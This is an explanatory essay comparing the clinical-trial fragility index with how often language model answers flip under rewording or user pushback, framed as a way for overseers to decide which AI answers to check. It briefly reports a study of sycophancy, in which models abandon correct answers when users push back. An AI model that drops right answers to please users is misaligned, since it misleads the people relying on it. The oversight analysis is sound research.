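# The fragility of correct AI answers as a signal for oversight

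## What it means for a conclusion to flip

Some medical researchers report a fragility index alongside the result of a clinical trial. The index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the result to lose statistical significance. *High continuous fragility index values for randomised controlled trials* found a median index of 1 across eight outcomes from four trials of a knee-ligament operation, so a different outcome for one patient would typically have been enough to remove significance.

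Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do something that looks similar. In an example from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on software for altering questions, a model correctly picked a brick wall as the opaque object in a list. After some spaces in the question were doubled, the same model picked stained glass windows.

Researchers who use the fragility index treat a low value as a warning about the trial. Does an AI answer that flips after a trivial rewording deserve the same suspicion? This matters to people who oversee AI systems, because they can't check every answer and would like an easy way to tell which ones to check.

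### The trial side

A simple trial ends in a two-by-two table. The rows are the treatment and control groups, and the columns separate patients who had some event, such as a heart attack, from those who didn't. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, give a simulated example with 400 patients in each group:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 20 | 380 |
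| Control | 15 | 385 |

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the treatment had no effect. Here 35 patients had the event, 20 in one group and 15 in the other. If the treatment did nothing, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the p-value is 0.49. By convention a result is significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is far above that.

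Now suppose seven of the 15 control patients who had the event had escaped it. The split becomes 20 to 8, the p-value drops to 0.03, and the trial has a significant result. Six such changes would not have been enough, so the index is seven. (Alexander and colleagues write it as −7, with the minus sign marking a result that started out nonsignificant. The more familiar use of the index runs the other way, from significant to nonsignificant.)

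Many people misread a p-value as the probability that the treatment is useless or the probability that chance alone produced the data, according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*. *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs* describes the 0.05 threshold as useful but arbitrary and traces it to a 1925 textbook by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher meant the p-value to help decide whether a result deserved further investigation, according to *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers*, but later researchers turned it into a yes-or-no verdict. A conclusion can flip only because of that verdict, since the p-value itself moves gradually as outcomes change.

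### Why a model can change its answer with no help

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities,

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and the software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters.

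*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service system with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. These probabilities imply that two runs on an identical request would choose different steps about 53% of the time at temperature 1 and about 24% of the time at temperature 0.5. An early difference can grow because the model picks each token based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen.

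Some variation remains even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, because the scores often fluctuate between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) attributes this to the provider's servers, which process each request in a batch with other people's and may send the next one to different hardware.

Attributing a flip to a rewording therefore requires a matched control, meaning the same test run without the rewording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an experiment on how phrasing affects AI players in a social-deduction game, replays each saved position without rewriting for this reason. The amount of change in these unaltered runs is the noise floor. Suppose a model changes its answer on 10% of questions when they are repeated word for word, and on 12% when they are reworded. The rewording then accounts for about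 two of those 12 percentage points. Trials don't have this problem, because the same two-by-two table gives the same p-value every time.

### Ways to alter a question

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's input. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) sorts perturbations of school maths problems into seven families. Six of them do not change the correct answer: rewording, typing errors, layout changes, irrelevant sentences, extra padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses even smaller edits, swapping the names of the characters in a problem or changing "60%" to "60 percent".

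Meaning-preserving perturbations can reveal an error even when nobody knows the correct answer. If a question has one correct answer and the edit hasn't changed it, two different answers can't both be right. A flip therefore proves that at least one of them is wrong, though not necessarily the first.

The argument fails if the edit changed the meaning, which even small edits can do. Tran's catalogue lists 68 perturbations, and a separate language model judged whether the altered texts still meant the same as the originals. Layout changes always passed, but edits to individual words, such as typos and synonyms, passed only 74% of the time. That figure is rough because the test used only six source texts, but someone still has to check that an edit preserved the meaning before drawing conclusions from a flip.

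Pushback is a user message that disputes the model's answer or asserts a different one. It doesn't change which answer is correct. Unlike a rewording, it claims that the model's answer is wrong, and in real conversations that claim is sometimes true. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separate messages that state the opposite verdict from messages that only challenge the answer. They subtract the result of a matched control that deletes the user's line and keeps every other character. They also point out that a single flip rate doesn't distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that abandons a right answer under pressure.

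When the facts in a question change, the answer *should* flip. *NumPert* (2025) alters the numbers in true claims to make them false, and a model that keeps its verdict of "true" has failed. Golsefid's seventh family makes maths problems unanswerable. All four models in that study did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, computing an answer when they should have flagged the impossibility. An overseer who treated steadiness as a good sign would have rated those answers highly.

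Even harmless edits can flip an answer from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each flipped on about 19.5% of questions under the same kind of perturbation, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words (such as "off" for "of") barely moved any model's accuracy on a science test of 1,172 questions, though it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

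### Finding errors and spotting luck

*Fragile Reasoning* counts a flip only when the model was right before the edit and wrong after it. This definition is sensible in a laboratory, but it requires an answer key. An overseer of a system in daily use has no key and sees only that the answer changed. A fragility signal might therefore have two separate uses: measuring how often edits make right answers wrong when there is a key, and detecting unstable answers when there isn't.

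One job is to find the wrong answers among all the answers, when nobody knows yet which they are. The usual score for this is the AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. (*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives the mirror image, the probability that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, which comes to the same number.) A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Here is an invented example, in which an overseer tries ten rewordings on each of five answers:

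| Answer | Rewordings that flip it | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | wrong |
| B | 3 | right |
| C | 2 | right |
| D | 1 | wrong |
| E | 0 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. A looks more suspect than all three right answers, so three pairs are in the correct order. D looks more suspect than only one right answer, E, which adds a fourth. Four pairs out of six gives an AUROC of 0.67.

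The overseer still has to decide how to act on the ranking. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the usual options: withhold the answer, verify it against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model, or pass it to a human expert. If the overseer checks every answer with three flips or more and accepts the rest, they catch the error in A, check B needlessly, and miss the error in D. Two of the three accepted answers are right, against three of five if the overseer had accepted everything. A stricter rule that accepted only E would have made no mistakes but would have left four answers to check. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which accepting fewer outputs raises the accuracy of those accepted. Where to draw the line depends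 on what a check costs and how much harm an error does, neither of which the AUROC measures.

D is hard to catch because any cutoff that flags it also sends B and C for checking. In the extreme case, a self-consistent error, the model repeats the same wrong answer every time, so there may be no flips to find.

A flip test that needs ten extra calls to the model should be judged against simpler ways of predicting whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), unprompted hedges such as "I think" reached an AUROC of only 0.56, and three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Asking a model how confident it is works better. Wang and Zhang compared four ways of asking, on three question sets and four models, and got average AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.77 from a single reply and between 0.79 and 0.83 when they combined five.

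The other job is to find out whether a model that got a question right would do so again or was lucky. It starts with answers already known to be right, for instance because someone graded them before the system went into service. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of easy questions, each with four closely related versions, and ran every version six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They were estimated to be right on sixteen tries out of sixteen, four on each version, only 85.8% of the time on average.

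That drop is smaller than it would be if the model made its mistakes at random. A model with 97% accuracy would then get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power), so the mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions. Most of the right answers are dependable and a minority are lucky, so a signal that picks out the lucky ones would be useful. But Kelly and colleagues selected their questions partly because some model had already failed them, so lucky answers are probably rarer in ordinary use.

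A signal that identifies lucky correct answers can still fail to find errors. If a model's lucky correct answers flipped often and its wrong answers never did, flips would separate the lucky correct answers from the other correct ones. But an overseer who used flips to look for errors would check correct answers and accept wrong ones. Experiments that start only with correct answers can't rule this out, because they don't measure how often wrong answers flip.

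### Where the analogy fits

With these pieces in place, the comparison looks like this:

| | Clinical trial | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| What someone alters | A patient's outcome | The question or conversation (a perturbation) |
| What may flip | The verdict "significant" or "not significant" | The model's final answer |
| Where it flips | The p-value crosses 0.05 | A different answer replaces the original |
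| What one counts | The fewest patients needed | The number or size of perturbations before the first flip |
| Threshold for worry | An index of 3 or less, by common usage | A cutoff the overseer picks |
| Decision | How far to rely on the trial | Accept, check or reject the answer |
| Available alterations | The patients in the trial | No fixed list |

Surgical researchers Hinton, Kerr and colleagues (2026) report the figure of 3 as the general view in *Fragility of Randomized Clinical Trials Using Small Bite, Small Walk*.

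The analogy first fails in the last row. The simulated trial has 800 patients. There are more than $4\times10^{16}$ ways to choose seven of them, but the list is complete, so "the fewest patients" has a definite value that two statisticians using the same test will agree on. Nobody can list every rewording of a question. Tran's 68 perturbations can be applied in any order, and the result depends on the order.

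Whether an answer flips depends partly on how many rewordings someone tries. If each rewording has an independent 2% chance of flipping an answer, five rewordings will produce at least one flip about 10% of the time and a hundred will do so about 87% of the time, even though the answer is equally fragile in both cases.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) divides confidently wrong answers into those that some rewording or change of settings corrects and those that no attempted change corrects. The paper notes that adding more attempts can move an answer out of the second group but never back into it. Its practical remedy is to use about ten rewordings, which produce labels that agree well with those from the full pool of 30 (0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This suggests that the labels don't require many rewordings. But the rest of the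 pool is just another 20 paraphrases of the same sort, so the agreement can't show how typos, irrelevant sentences or an insistent user would have affected the same answers.

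## The case for the fragility index in clinical trials

A doctor reading a trial report usually wants to know first whether the treatment works at all, and a p-value seems to give a yes-or-no answer. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed the fragility index in its current form because they thought this answer misled people. Readers may trust two results equally because the p-values match, even if one trial was far larger. They may also treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 very differently, although they are nearly equal.

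Walsh and colleagues suggested keeping the p-value, which doctors still used despite decades of criticism from statisticians, and printing a second number beside it. This number would show how easily a statistically significant result could have been non-significant, and it would be simple enough for readers with little statistical training.

### From Feinstein to Walsh

Walsh and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician Stuart Pocock, who in 1985 advised scepticism about any significant result that one event could undo. In 1990 the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein proposed a "unit fragility index". It switches one patient in one group from no event to event and one patient in the other group from event to no event, so the total number of events stays the same. According to Alexander and colleagues, Feinstein then measured the proportional change in the estimated effect.

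Suppose one of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, compared with nine of 100 on a placebo, a difference of eight percentage points. Feinstein's swap changes the counts to two and eight, which shrinks the difference by a quarter, to six points. If the counts had been 200 and 250 in groups of 4,000, the same swap would have shrunk the difference by only 4%.

Walter (1991), in *Statistical significance and fragility criteria for assessing a difference of two proportions*, considered whether a result is fragile, whether it is statistically significant, and whether the effect is large enough to matter. These three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers, and Walter discussed how to interpret each. He thought the index might be a useful addition to ordinary statistics but wanted more experience with it first.

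Feinstein changed the outcomes of a fixed number of patients and measured how the effect changed. In 2014, Walsh and colleagues, including Walter, reversed this procedure. Their version counts how many patients' outcomes must change from no event to event, in one group only, before the result loses statistical significance. They preferred it because a number of patients is easy to grasp, and because the older methods required deciding how large an effect must be to matter.

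### Counting the patients

The procedure starts from the two-by-two table of a trial with a significant result and equal numbers assigned to each group.

1. Find the group with fewer events.
2. Change one patient in that group from no event to event, which leaves the size of the group the same.
3. Recalculate the p-value with Fisher's exact test.
4. If the p-value is still below 0.05, return to step 2. Otherwise stop. The number of patients changed is the fragility index.

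Walsh and colleagues make their case with two invented trials of drugs to prevent heart attacks. They give every figure in this table except the second index, which comes from applying the four steps.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group | 100 | 4,000 |
| Heart attacks, drug against placebo | 1 against 9 | 200 against 250 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| p-value after one more heart attack on the drug | 0.06 | 0.02 |
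| Reduction in risk (95% confidence interval) | 89% (14% to 99%) | 20% (4% to 33%) |
| Fragility index | 1 | 9 |

Fisher's exact test takes the total number of heart attacks as given and works out how they would divide between the groups if the drug did nothing. The drug A trial had ten heart attacks among 200 patients. The probability that exactly $k$ of them fall in the drug group is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{100}{k}\binom{100}{10-k}}{\binom{200}{10}}.$$

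This comes to 0.0085 for one heart attack and 0.0008 for none. Adding the two, and doubling the sum to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.018. One more heart attack on the drug makes eleven in all, split two to nine, and the same calculation gives 0.058. Significance has gone after a single step. (It matters which group the change falls in. Removing one of the nine heart attacks on placebo would have left the p-value at 0.03.)

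In the drug B trial, the p-value is still just under 0.05 after eight extra heart attacks. The ninth raises it to about 0.054.

The confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, arguably contains this warning already. Walsh and colleagues think most readers only check whether the interval excludes zero. They also point out that the interval starts at a 14% reduction in risk for drug A and 4% for drug B, so someone who judged by the distance from zero would trust drug A's trial more, even though it was smaller. That is a fair point about a common habit, but drug A's interval is also extremely wide. A reader who noticed the width would know that the trial had measured the benefit very badly, and wouldn't need the index to find out.

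### How common low values are

Walsh and colleagues calculated the fragility index of 399 trials with significant results, published between 2004 and 2010 in five leading general medical journals. The trials had a median of 682 patients and 112 events. The median fragility index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less.

Forty trials reported significant results but had an index of zero, because their results were not significant under Fisher's test. That test uses only the final counts, whereas the original researchers had mostly used methods that account for when each event happened or adjust for differences between patients. An index of zero can therefore reflect a change of test as well as a weak result.

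The index also followed the p-value closely. Its median was 3 in trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 11 in trials with p-values between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 in trials with p-values below 0.001. Potter (2020) rejects the index in *Dismantling the Fragility Index*. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* summarises simulations by Carter and colleagues, who concluded that the index reflects the p-value.

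Later surveys found lower values in many specialties. *Fragility of clinical trials across research fields* (Holek, Bdair and colleagues, 2020) pooled 24 reviews and found a mean index of 4. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* (2025) collected 84 fragility studies from that field. Among the 18 that covered a whole subspecialty and gave a median, the middle value was 3.

These surveys show that many significant results depend on a few patients, but they don't show that such results are wrong more often than others. On that question, Walsh and colleagues cite a 2005 study by John Ioannidis of treatments that had looked effective in early trials. Later research found 16% of them ineffective and another 16% much less effective than first reported. Small size was the only feature of the early trials associated with these outcomes. Small trials tend to have low fragility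 indices, so the finding fits the case for the index, but it fits equally well with the simpler advice to distrust small trials.

### The magnesium trials

Walsh and colleagues' main example of a fragile result that failed is LIMIT-2, a trial most people would have called large. The trial, based in Leicester, enrolled 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks and gave them either magnesium or salt water through a drip for 24 hours. Deaths within 28 days were 24% lower in the magnesium group, with a p-value of 0.04 and a fragility index of 1.

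Three years after LIMIT-2, *ISIS-4* (Collins, Peto and colleagues, 1995) reported on a trial 25 times as large, with 58,050 patients from 1,086 hospitals. Within five weeks, 7.64% of the patients assigned to magnesium had died, against 7.24% of those who weren't. Walsh and colleagues suggest that doctors might have hesitated to believe LIMIT-2 if they had known that its result depended on one event.

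This supports the index only if LIMIT-2's result was a fluke, which some people disputed. The American College of Cardiology's *Second Leicester Magnesium Intervention Trial* (2010) lists dosing, differences between the patients and chance as possible reasons for the conflicting trial results. Woods and Fletcher (1994), in *Long-term outcome after intravenous magnesium sulphate in suspected acute myocardial infarction*, argued that the difference was due to timing. Heart muscle can be damaged when blood flow returns, so magnesium might only help if it is already in the blood by then. LIMIT-2 started magnesium before any clot-dissolving drug, and ISIS-4 generally started it afterwards. Woods and Fletcher also found that deaths in LIMIT-2 were still 16% lower in the magnesium group after an average of 2.7 years. But these were the same patients, so if the early difference was due to chance,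 it would also have affected the later figures.

The timing explanation hasn't held up well. Collins and colleagues found no benefit among the 23,000 ISIS-4 patients who entered the trial within six hours of their first symptoms, or among those who received no clot-dissolving drug. In another trial, *The Magnesium in Coronaries Study (MAGIC)*, doctors gave magnesium early to about half of 6,213 high-risk patients and a placebo to the rest, and the magnesium had no effect on deaths. Chance now looks like the best explanation for the LIMIT-2 result, and its fragility index of 1 would have been a fair warning of that.

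One such case shows that a trial with thousands of patients can have a significant result that would lose its significance if one patient's outcome were different, and that such a result can be wrong. It can't show how often that happens, because Walsh and colleagues chose it knowing that its result had turned out to be wrong. To find out whether a low index predicts failure, someone would have to calculate the index for many trials and compare how often low-index and high-index results were confirmed when other researchers repeated the trials. The 2014 paper doesn't include that comparison.

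The magnesium trials also produced an earlier failure that the index would have been less likely to catch. Before LIMIT-2, several very small trials with a total of about 1,000 patients had suggested that magnesium halved deaths. Collins and colleagues put the difference at three standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.003. That result was far from borderline, but it was wrong too. They distrusted it because such a large benefit was implausible from the start, and their remedy was to run trials big enough to record thousands of deaths.

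### Patients whose outcomes nobody knows

A trial with an index of 1 would lose significance if one patient's outcome changed, but such a change may not be realistic if the outcome is death and the hospital recorded it properly. Two of the 2014 authors later conceded this point in *The fragility of trial results involves more than statistical significance alone* (Walter, Thabane and Briel, 2020), which gives examples where the changes needed to remove significance were unlikely to occur.

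Some outcomes really are unknown, however, because patients move away, withdraw their consent or stop answering letters. Researchers call these patients "lost to follow-up". If a trial has an index of 3 and lost 20 patients, the missing outcomes might be enough to change whether the result is statistically significant. Comparing the index with the number of patients lost is the best use of it, because missing outcomes are a known source of error and trial reports often count them.

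Walsh and colleagues found 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients were lost to follow-up. The median was nine, and in 53% of the trials the number lost exceeded the fragility index. Because the index adds events to only one group, they also compared it with the losses from that group alone. The share fell to 43%, which is still a lot for trials in leading journals.

Comparing the index with the number of patients lost can rank trials quite differently from the index alone. *The Fragility Index in Multicenter Randomized Controlled Critical Care Trials* (Ridgeon, Young and colleagues, 2016) studied 56 trials in which a treatment had significantly changed the death rate. The median index was only 2, much lower than in the general journals, yet just 12.5% of the trials had lost more patients than their index. Presumably it is easier to find out whether an intensive-care patient died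 than to track a milder outcome for years. A trial with a high index can also have lost more patients than its index. LITFL's *Fragility Index*, a page on a critical-care teaching site, gives the example of CRASH-2, a trial of a drug to reduce bleeding after injury, which had an index of 48 but had lost 84 patients.

Even so, losing more patients than the index only means that the missing outcomes *could* undo the result. Suppose the drug B trial had lost touch with 40 patients in the drug group and recorded them as free of heart attacks. Forty is far more than the index of nine, but about 5% of the drug group had heart attacks, so we would expect about two among the missing 40. Reaching nine would take a rate more than four times as high, and nine would be enough only if the placebo group had no unrecorded heart attacks. To undo the CRASH-2 result, more than half of all the missing patients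 would have to be treated patients whose deaths went unrecorded.

A better check is to assume a range of event rates for the missing patients and see which results stay significant. Fong, Ford and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials*, did this for significant results in heart research. In their harshest plausible case, patients missing from the treatment group had events at three times the rate of those who stayed, while patients missing from the control group had them at the ordinary rate. Under that assumption, 16% of trials lost significance, compared with 2% under a milder one. Walsh and colleagues surveyed different trials, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 16% and 53% suggests that comparing the index with the number of patients lost flags many results that would hold up. The comparison is useful as a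 quick screen for trials that need the fuller analysis.

### Results that start out nonsignificant

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and read "not significant" as "doesn't work". The reverse fragility index is meant to guard against this. It counts how many events must be removed from the group with fewer events before the p-value drops below 0.05. The seven control patients in the simulated trial described earlier are an example.

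Khan, Fonarow and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial*, calculated the reverse index for 167 trials from three leading journals. The median was 8, the same as for Walsh and colleagues' significant results, and 41% of the trials had lost more patients to follow-up than their reverse index. In one of their examples, a trial of surgery for heart failure called STICH, the result was not significant after five years, with a reverse index of 5, but was significant after ten. This change seems to support the index, but it came from following the patients for longer, not from correcting a few mistaken outcomes.

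More recently, researchers have applied the method to meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse fragility index shows high fragility in Cochrane meta-analyses*, examined 280 nonsignificant pooled results from reviews issued in 2025 by Cochrane, a publisher of medical evidence reviews. The median meta-analysis combined five studies and about 1,000 patients, and changing three outcomes would have made the median result significant. Low values are unsurprising because the study included only results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20. But the researchers are right to advise that a result this close to significance is poor evidence that a treatment does nothing.

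Both groups also divide the reverse index by the number of patients to compare trials of different sizes. The same adjustment to the ordinary fragility index changes drug A's index of 1 among 200 patients to 5 per 1,000, and drug B's index of 9 among 8,000 to about 1.1 per 1,000. Drug B then looks more fragile, the opposite of what Walsh and colleagues wanted their example to show.

Interpreting a low reverse index also requires knowing whether the trial was close to showing benefit or harm. In ISIS-4, one of the largest heart trials of its time, slightly more patients died with magnesium than without it. By the usual calculation, about ten fewer deaths among the 29,039 control patients would have made the difference significant, so the trial has a reverse index of roughly 10. That significant result would have been evidence that magnesium increases deaths. Changing any ten outcomes would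 not have come close to showing that it prevents them.

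## The case against the fragility index

In the 2014 survey by Walsh and colleagues, the trials with the smallest p-values had the highest fragility indices. Critics soon asked whether the new number added anything to the old one. Carter, McKie and Storlie called their 2017 article on the subject *The Fragility Index: A P-value in sheep's clothing?*

According to *Reply* (2018), a letter from researchers answering comments on their own study, Carter and colleagues simulated 60,000 trials of 100 to 1,000 patients per group. They calculated the p-value and the fragility index for each trial, and a higher index did not indicate a stronger effect. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* adds that the index rose with the number of patients even though the true response rates stayed the same.

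### How closely the index follows the p-value

A rough formula connects the two numbers. Suppose the groups are equal in size and events are uncommon. If the treatment does nothing, the gap between the groups' event counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{E}$, where $E$ is the total number of events. The result is significant as long as the gap is larger than $1.96\sqrt{E}$. Each patient whose outcome changes narrows the gap by one, so

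$$\text{fragility index} \approx (z-1.96)\sqrt{E},$$

where $z$ is the gap in standard deviations. A smaller p-value means a larger $z$.

The trials of Walsh and colleagues' two hypothetical drugs both had p-values just under 0.02, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.37. The formula gives an index of 1.3 for drug A's trial, which had 10 heart attacks, and 8.7 for drug B's, which had 450. The true values are 1 and 9.

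So the index depends on the number of events as well as the p-value, but the broader complaint that it contains no new information still holds. Palmer (2022), in *Randomised Controlled Trials*, simulated 9,000 trials and predicted the index from the p-value, the number of patients, the observed effect and the death rate in the control group. The prediction accounted for 99% of the variation in the index, as expected, since the index can be calculated from the four counts in a trial's two-by-two table.

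Studies of real trials report a much wider range of correlations. They cover head and neck cancer (Suresh, Go and colleagues, 2024, *The fragility index*); surgery on children (Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski, 2022, *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*); babies born early (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2022, *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*); and severe brain injury (*The weakness of fragility index exposed*).

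| Field | Correlation between index and p-value | Kind of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | −0.37 | Straight-line |
| Surgery on children | −0.71 | Rank |
| Severe brain injury | −0.83 | Straight-line, using the logarithm of the p-value |
| Preterm infants | −0.86 | Rank |

Much of the spread probably comes from the methods. A straight-line correlation is strong only if equal drops in the p-value go with equal rises in the index, and they don't. When the p-value drops from 0.04 to 0.01, $z$ rises by about 0.5. When it drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, which is a third as large a drop, $z$ rises by 1.3. Taking logarithms avoids this problem, and so does using a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the trials. Suresh and colleagues appear to have done neither.

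They also compared the index with the p-values printed in the trial reports, which often came from a test other than Fisher's exact test. In 42 of their 123 trials, Fisher's exact test did not find the result significant, so the index was 0 whatever p-value the trial reported. This weakens the correlation.

The same mismatch affects a result from Schröder and colleagues, who found that trials with an index of 1 had p-values from 0.003 to 0.039. By their conversion to coin tosses, the weakest result is about as surprising as five heads in a row and the strongest as eight. But the trial with the p-value of 0.003 had only 42 patients. With two equal groups of 21, changing one outcome couldn't move Fisher's p-value from 0.003 to above 0.05, so the original researchers must have used another test. Some of the variation that Schröder and colleagues attribute to the index therefore comes from disagreement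 between tests.

Differences in trial size also weaken the correlation, because the index depends on the number of events, but they don't explain the contrast between the top and bottom rows of the table. The middle half of the preterm trials ranged from 80 to about 368 patients, a wider spread than the 56 to 213 in the head and neck cancer trials.

Defenders of the index accept most of this criticism. Baer, Gaudino and colleagues agree in *The Fragility Index Can Be Used For Sample Size Calculations* (2021) that a higher index is not conceptually different from a lower p-value. They argue that doctors find a number of patients easier to understand than a probability. Ease of understanding is a reasonable goal for a statistic, but it makes the case for the index depend on how well readers interpret it.

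### Why small trials get low values

Potter's objection is more fundamental. If two trials have the same p-value, the smaller one has fewer events and therefore usually a lower index. Many readers will conclude that the smaller trial provides weaker evidence. Potter argues that they are wrong when the trials are unbiased, and shows this by calculating the posterior probability that the treatment works, which is the probability given the trial's result.

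The two invented drugs can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that before each trial the drug was as likely to work as not. If it doesn't work, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group. If it does work, each heart attack has some smaller probability $q$ of occurring in the drug group. When $k$ of the $E$ heart attacks occur in the drug group, the result favours the view that the drug works by a factor of about

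$$(2q)^k\,(2(1-q))^{E-k}.$$

Suppose drug A, if it works, prevents 60% of heart attacks. The drug group then has 0.4 heart attacks for each one in the placebo group, so $q$ is 0.4/1.4, or 2/7. One heart attack on the drug and nine on placebo would multiply the odds that the drug works by 14. Suppose drug B, if it works, prevents 25%, which makes $q$ equal to 3/7. For this drug, 200 heart attacks against 250 would multiply the odds by 13. Starting from even odds, both drugs have a posterior probability of about 93%, yet the fragility index is 1 for drug A's trial and 9 for drug B's.

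This happens because the much more lopsided split in drug A's trial compensates for its small number of events. Schröder and colleagues add that the index favours drug B's trial even though drug A showed the far larger benefit.

They consider this especially harmful in their own field, where many conditions are rare and large trials are impossible. One of their examples is an operation on unborn babies with a hole in the diaphragm. In the trial they cite, the risk of death was ten times as high without the operation, but the fragility index was only 3.

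There is a good reply to Potter, although it doesn't save the index. The 93% for drug A depends on the assumption that a working drug would prevent 60% of heart attacks, and few treatments do that well. Murad, Balla and colleagues explain in *Thresholds for interpreting the fragility index* that GRADE, a widely used system for grading medical evidence, suggests 25% to 30% as a plausible reduction in risk. If drug A could prevent only 25% of heart attacks, the factor would drop from 14 to about 3 and its posterior probability to 74%, while drug B's would stay at 93%.

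Doctors are often right to be more suspicious of a small trial with a spectacular result, because the apparent benefit is implausibly large. Collins and colleagues distrusted the early magnesium trials for the same reason. A fragility index of 1 can't distinguish such a trial from a small trial of a treatment that really does have a huge effect.

Potter's argument also applies only to trials conducted without bias. If hospitals misrecord outcomes or lose touch with patients, those errors can more easily change a result that depends on a few events. Potter separately considers using the index to measure such problems and finds that it does so poorly. Potter instead recommends a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under specific assumptions about what went wrong. Fong and colleagues' check on missing heart patients was one such analysis.

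### Sound trials with low values

Researchers usually decide what size of benefit would matter, then calculate how many patients they need to have a good chance of detecting it. That chance is the trial's power, and the usual targets are 80% and 90%. Researchers don't usually recruit more patients than necessary, because doing so costs money and exposes more people to a treatment that might harm them.

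A trial planned in this way will often have a low index even if everything goes well. When a treatment works exactly as well as the planners assumed, a trial with 80% power typically produces a $z$ of about 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005. The rough formula then gives an index of $0.84\sqrt{E}$. To reach an index of 20, the trial would need about 570 events. (Schröder and colleagues say that such trials will usually end with p-values just below 0.05, which is too pessimistic.)

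*The weakness of fragility index exposed* calculated the index for 760 hypothetical trials. The trials covered five levels of power, with control-group risks from 5% to 40% and treatments that ranged from halving the risk to doubling it. Each trial had exactly the numbers of events its planners would have expected. Negative values in this table are reverse fragility indices, which are used for results that were not significant.

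| Power | Median index | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | −12 to −2 |
| 60% | −2 | −4 to −1 |
| 70% | 1 | −2 to 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 to 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 to 55 |

The significant results had a median fragility index of 5. Even moderately large trials with good power could have an index under 20, and the highest index, 55, required 34,078 patients. Among the 43 real brain-injury trials in the same study, the significant results had a median index of 3.

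These simulated values are slightly too low. The study set its sample sizes with a formula for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and needs fewer patients, but it seems to have calculated the index with the usual two-sided test. Baer and colleagues avoided this mismatch when they reconstructed the plans for FAME, a trial of two ways to guide stent placement in heart patients. They found that a trial of that size, with 80% power, would have a median index of about 8. That is higher than 4, but many reviewers would still call it fragile.

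Palmer simulated 9,000 unbiased trials of treatments with a real effect, which reduced deaths by 5, 10 or 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 30%. The index still varied with the trial's size and power. Palmer concludes that the index provides no information about a trial's validity and that calling such trials fragile discredits good research.

However, a valid trial can be honestly run and properly planned and still leave a lot of doubt, and a low index can fairly describe that doubt. Baer and colleagues see the low values as a fault in the planning, because they think the usual calculations unintentionally produce fragile trials. FAME ended with an index of 4, half the value expected from its plan, which Baer and colleagues suggest was due to either chance or a wrong guess about the size of the effect.

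Neither side has shown that the usual targets for power are wrong. But the simulations undermine one common use of the index, which is to judge the quality of a specialty's research. A median of 3 or 4 in a survey of some specialty doesn't show that its research is bad, because ordinary planning would produce values not much higher.

### The missing cut-off

Any overseer needs to know which fragility index values should cause concern, and researchers haven't agreed on a cutoff. Hinton and colleagues reported that the cutoff is generally considered to be 3, while Suresh and colleagues regard any result with an index below 10 as dependent on "just a few patients".

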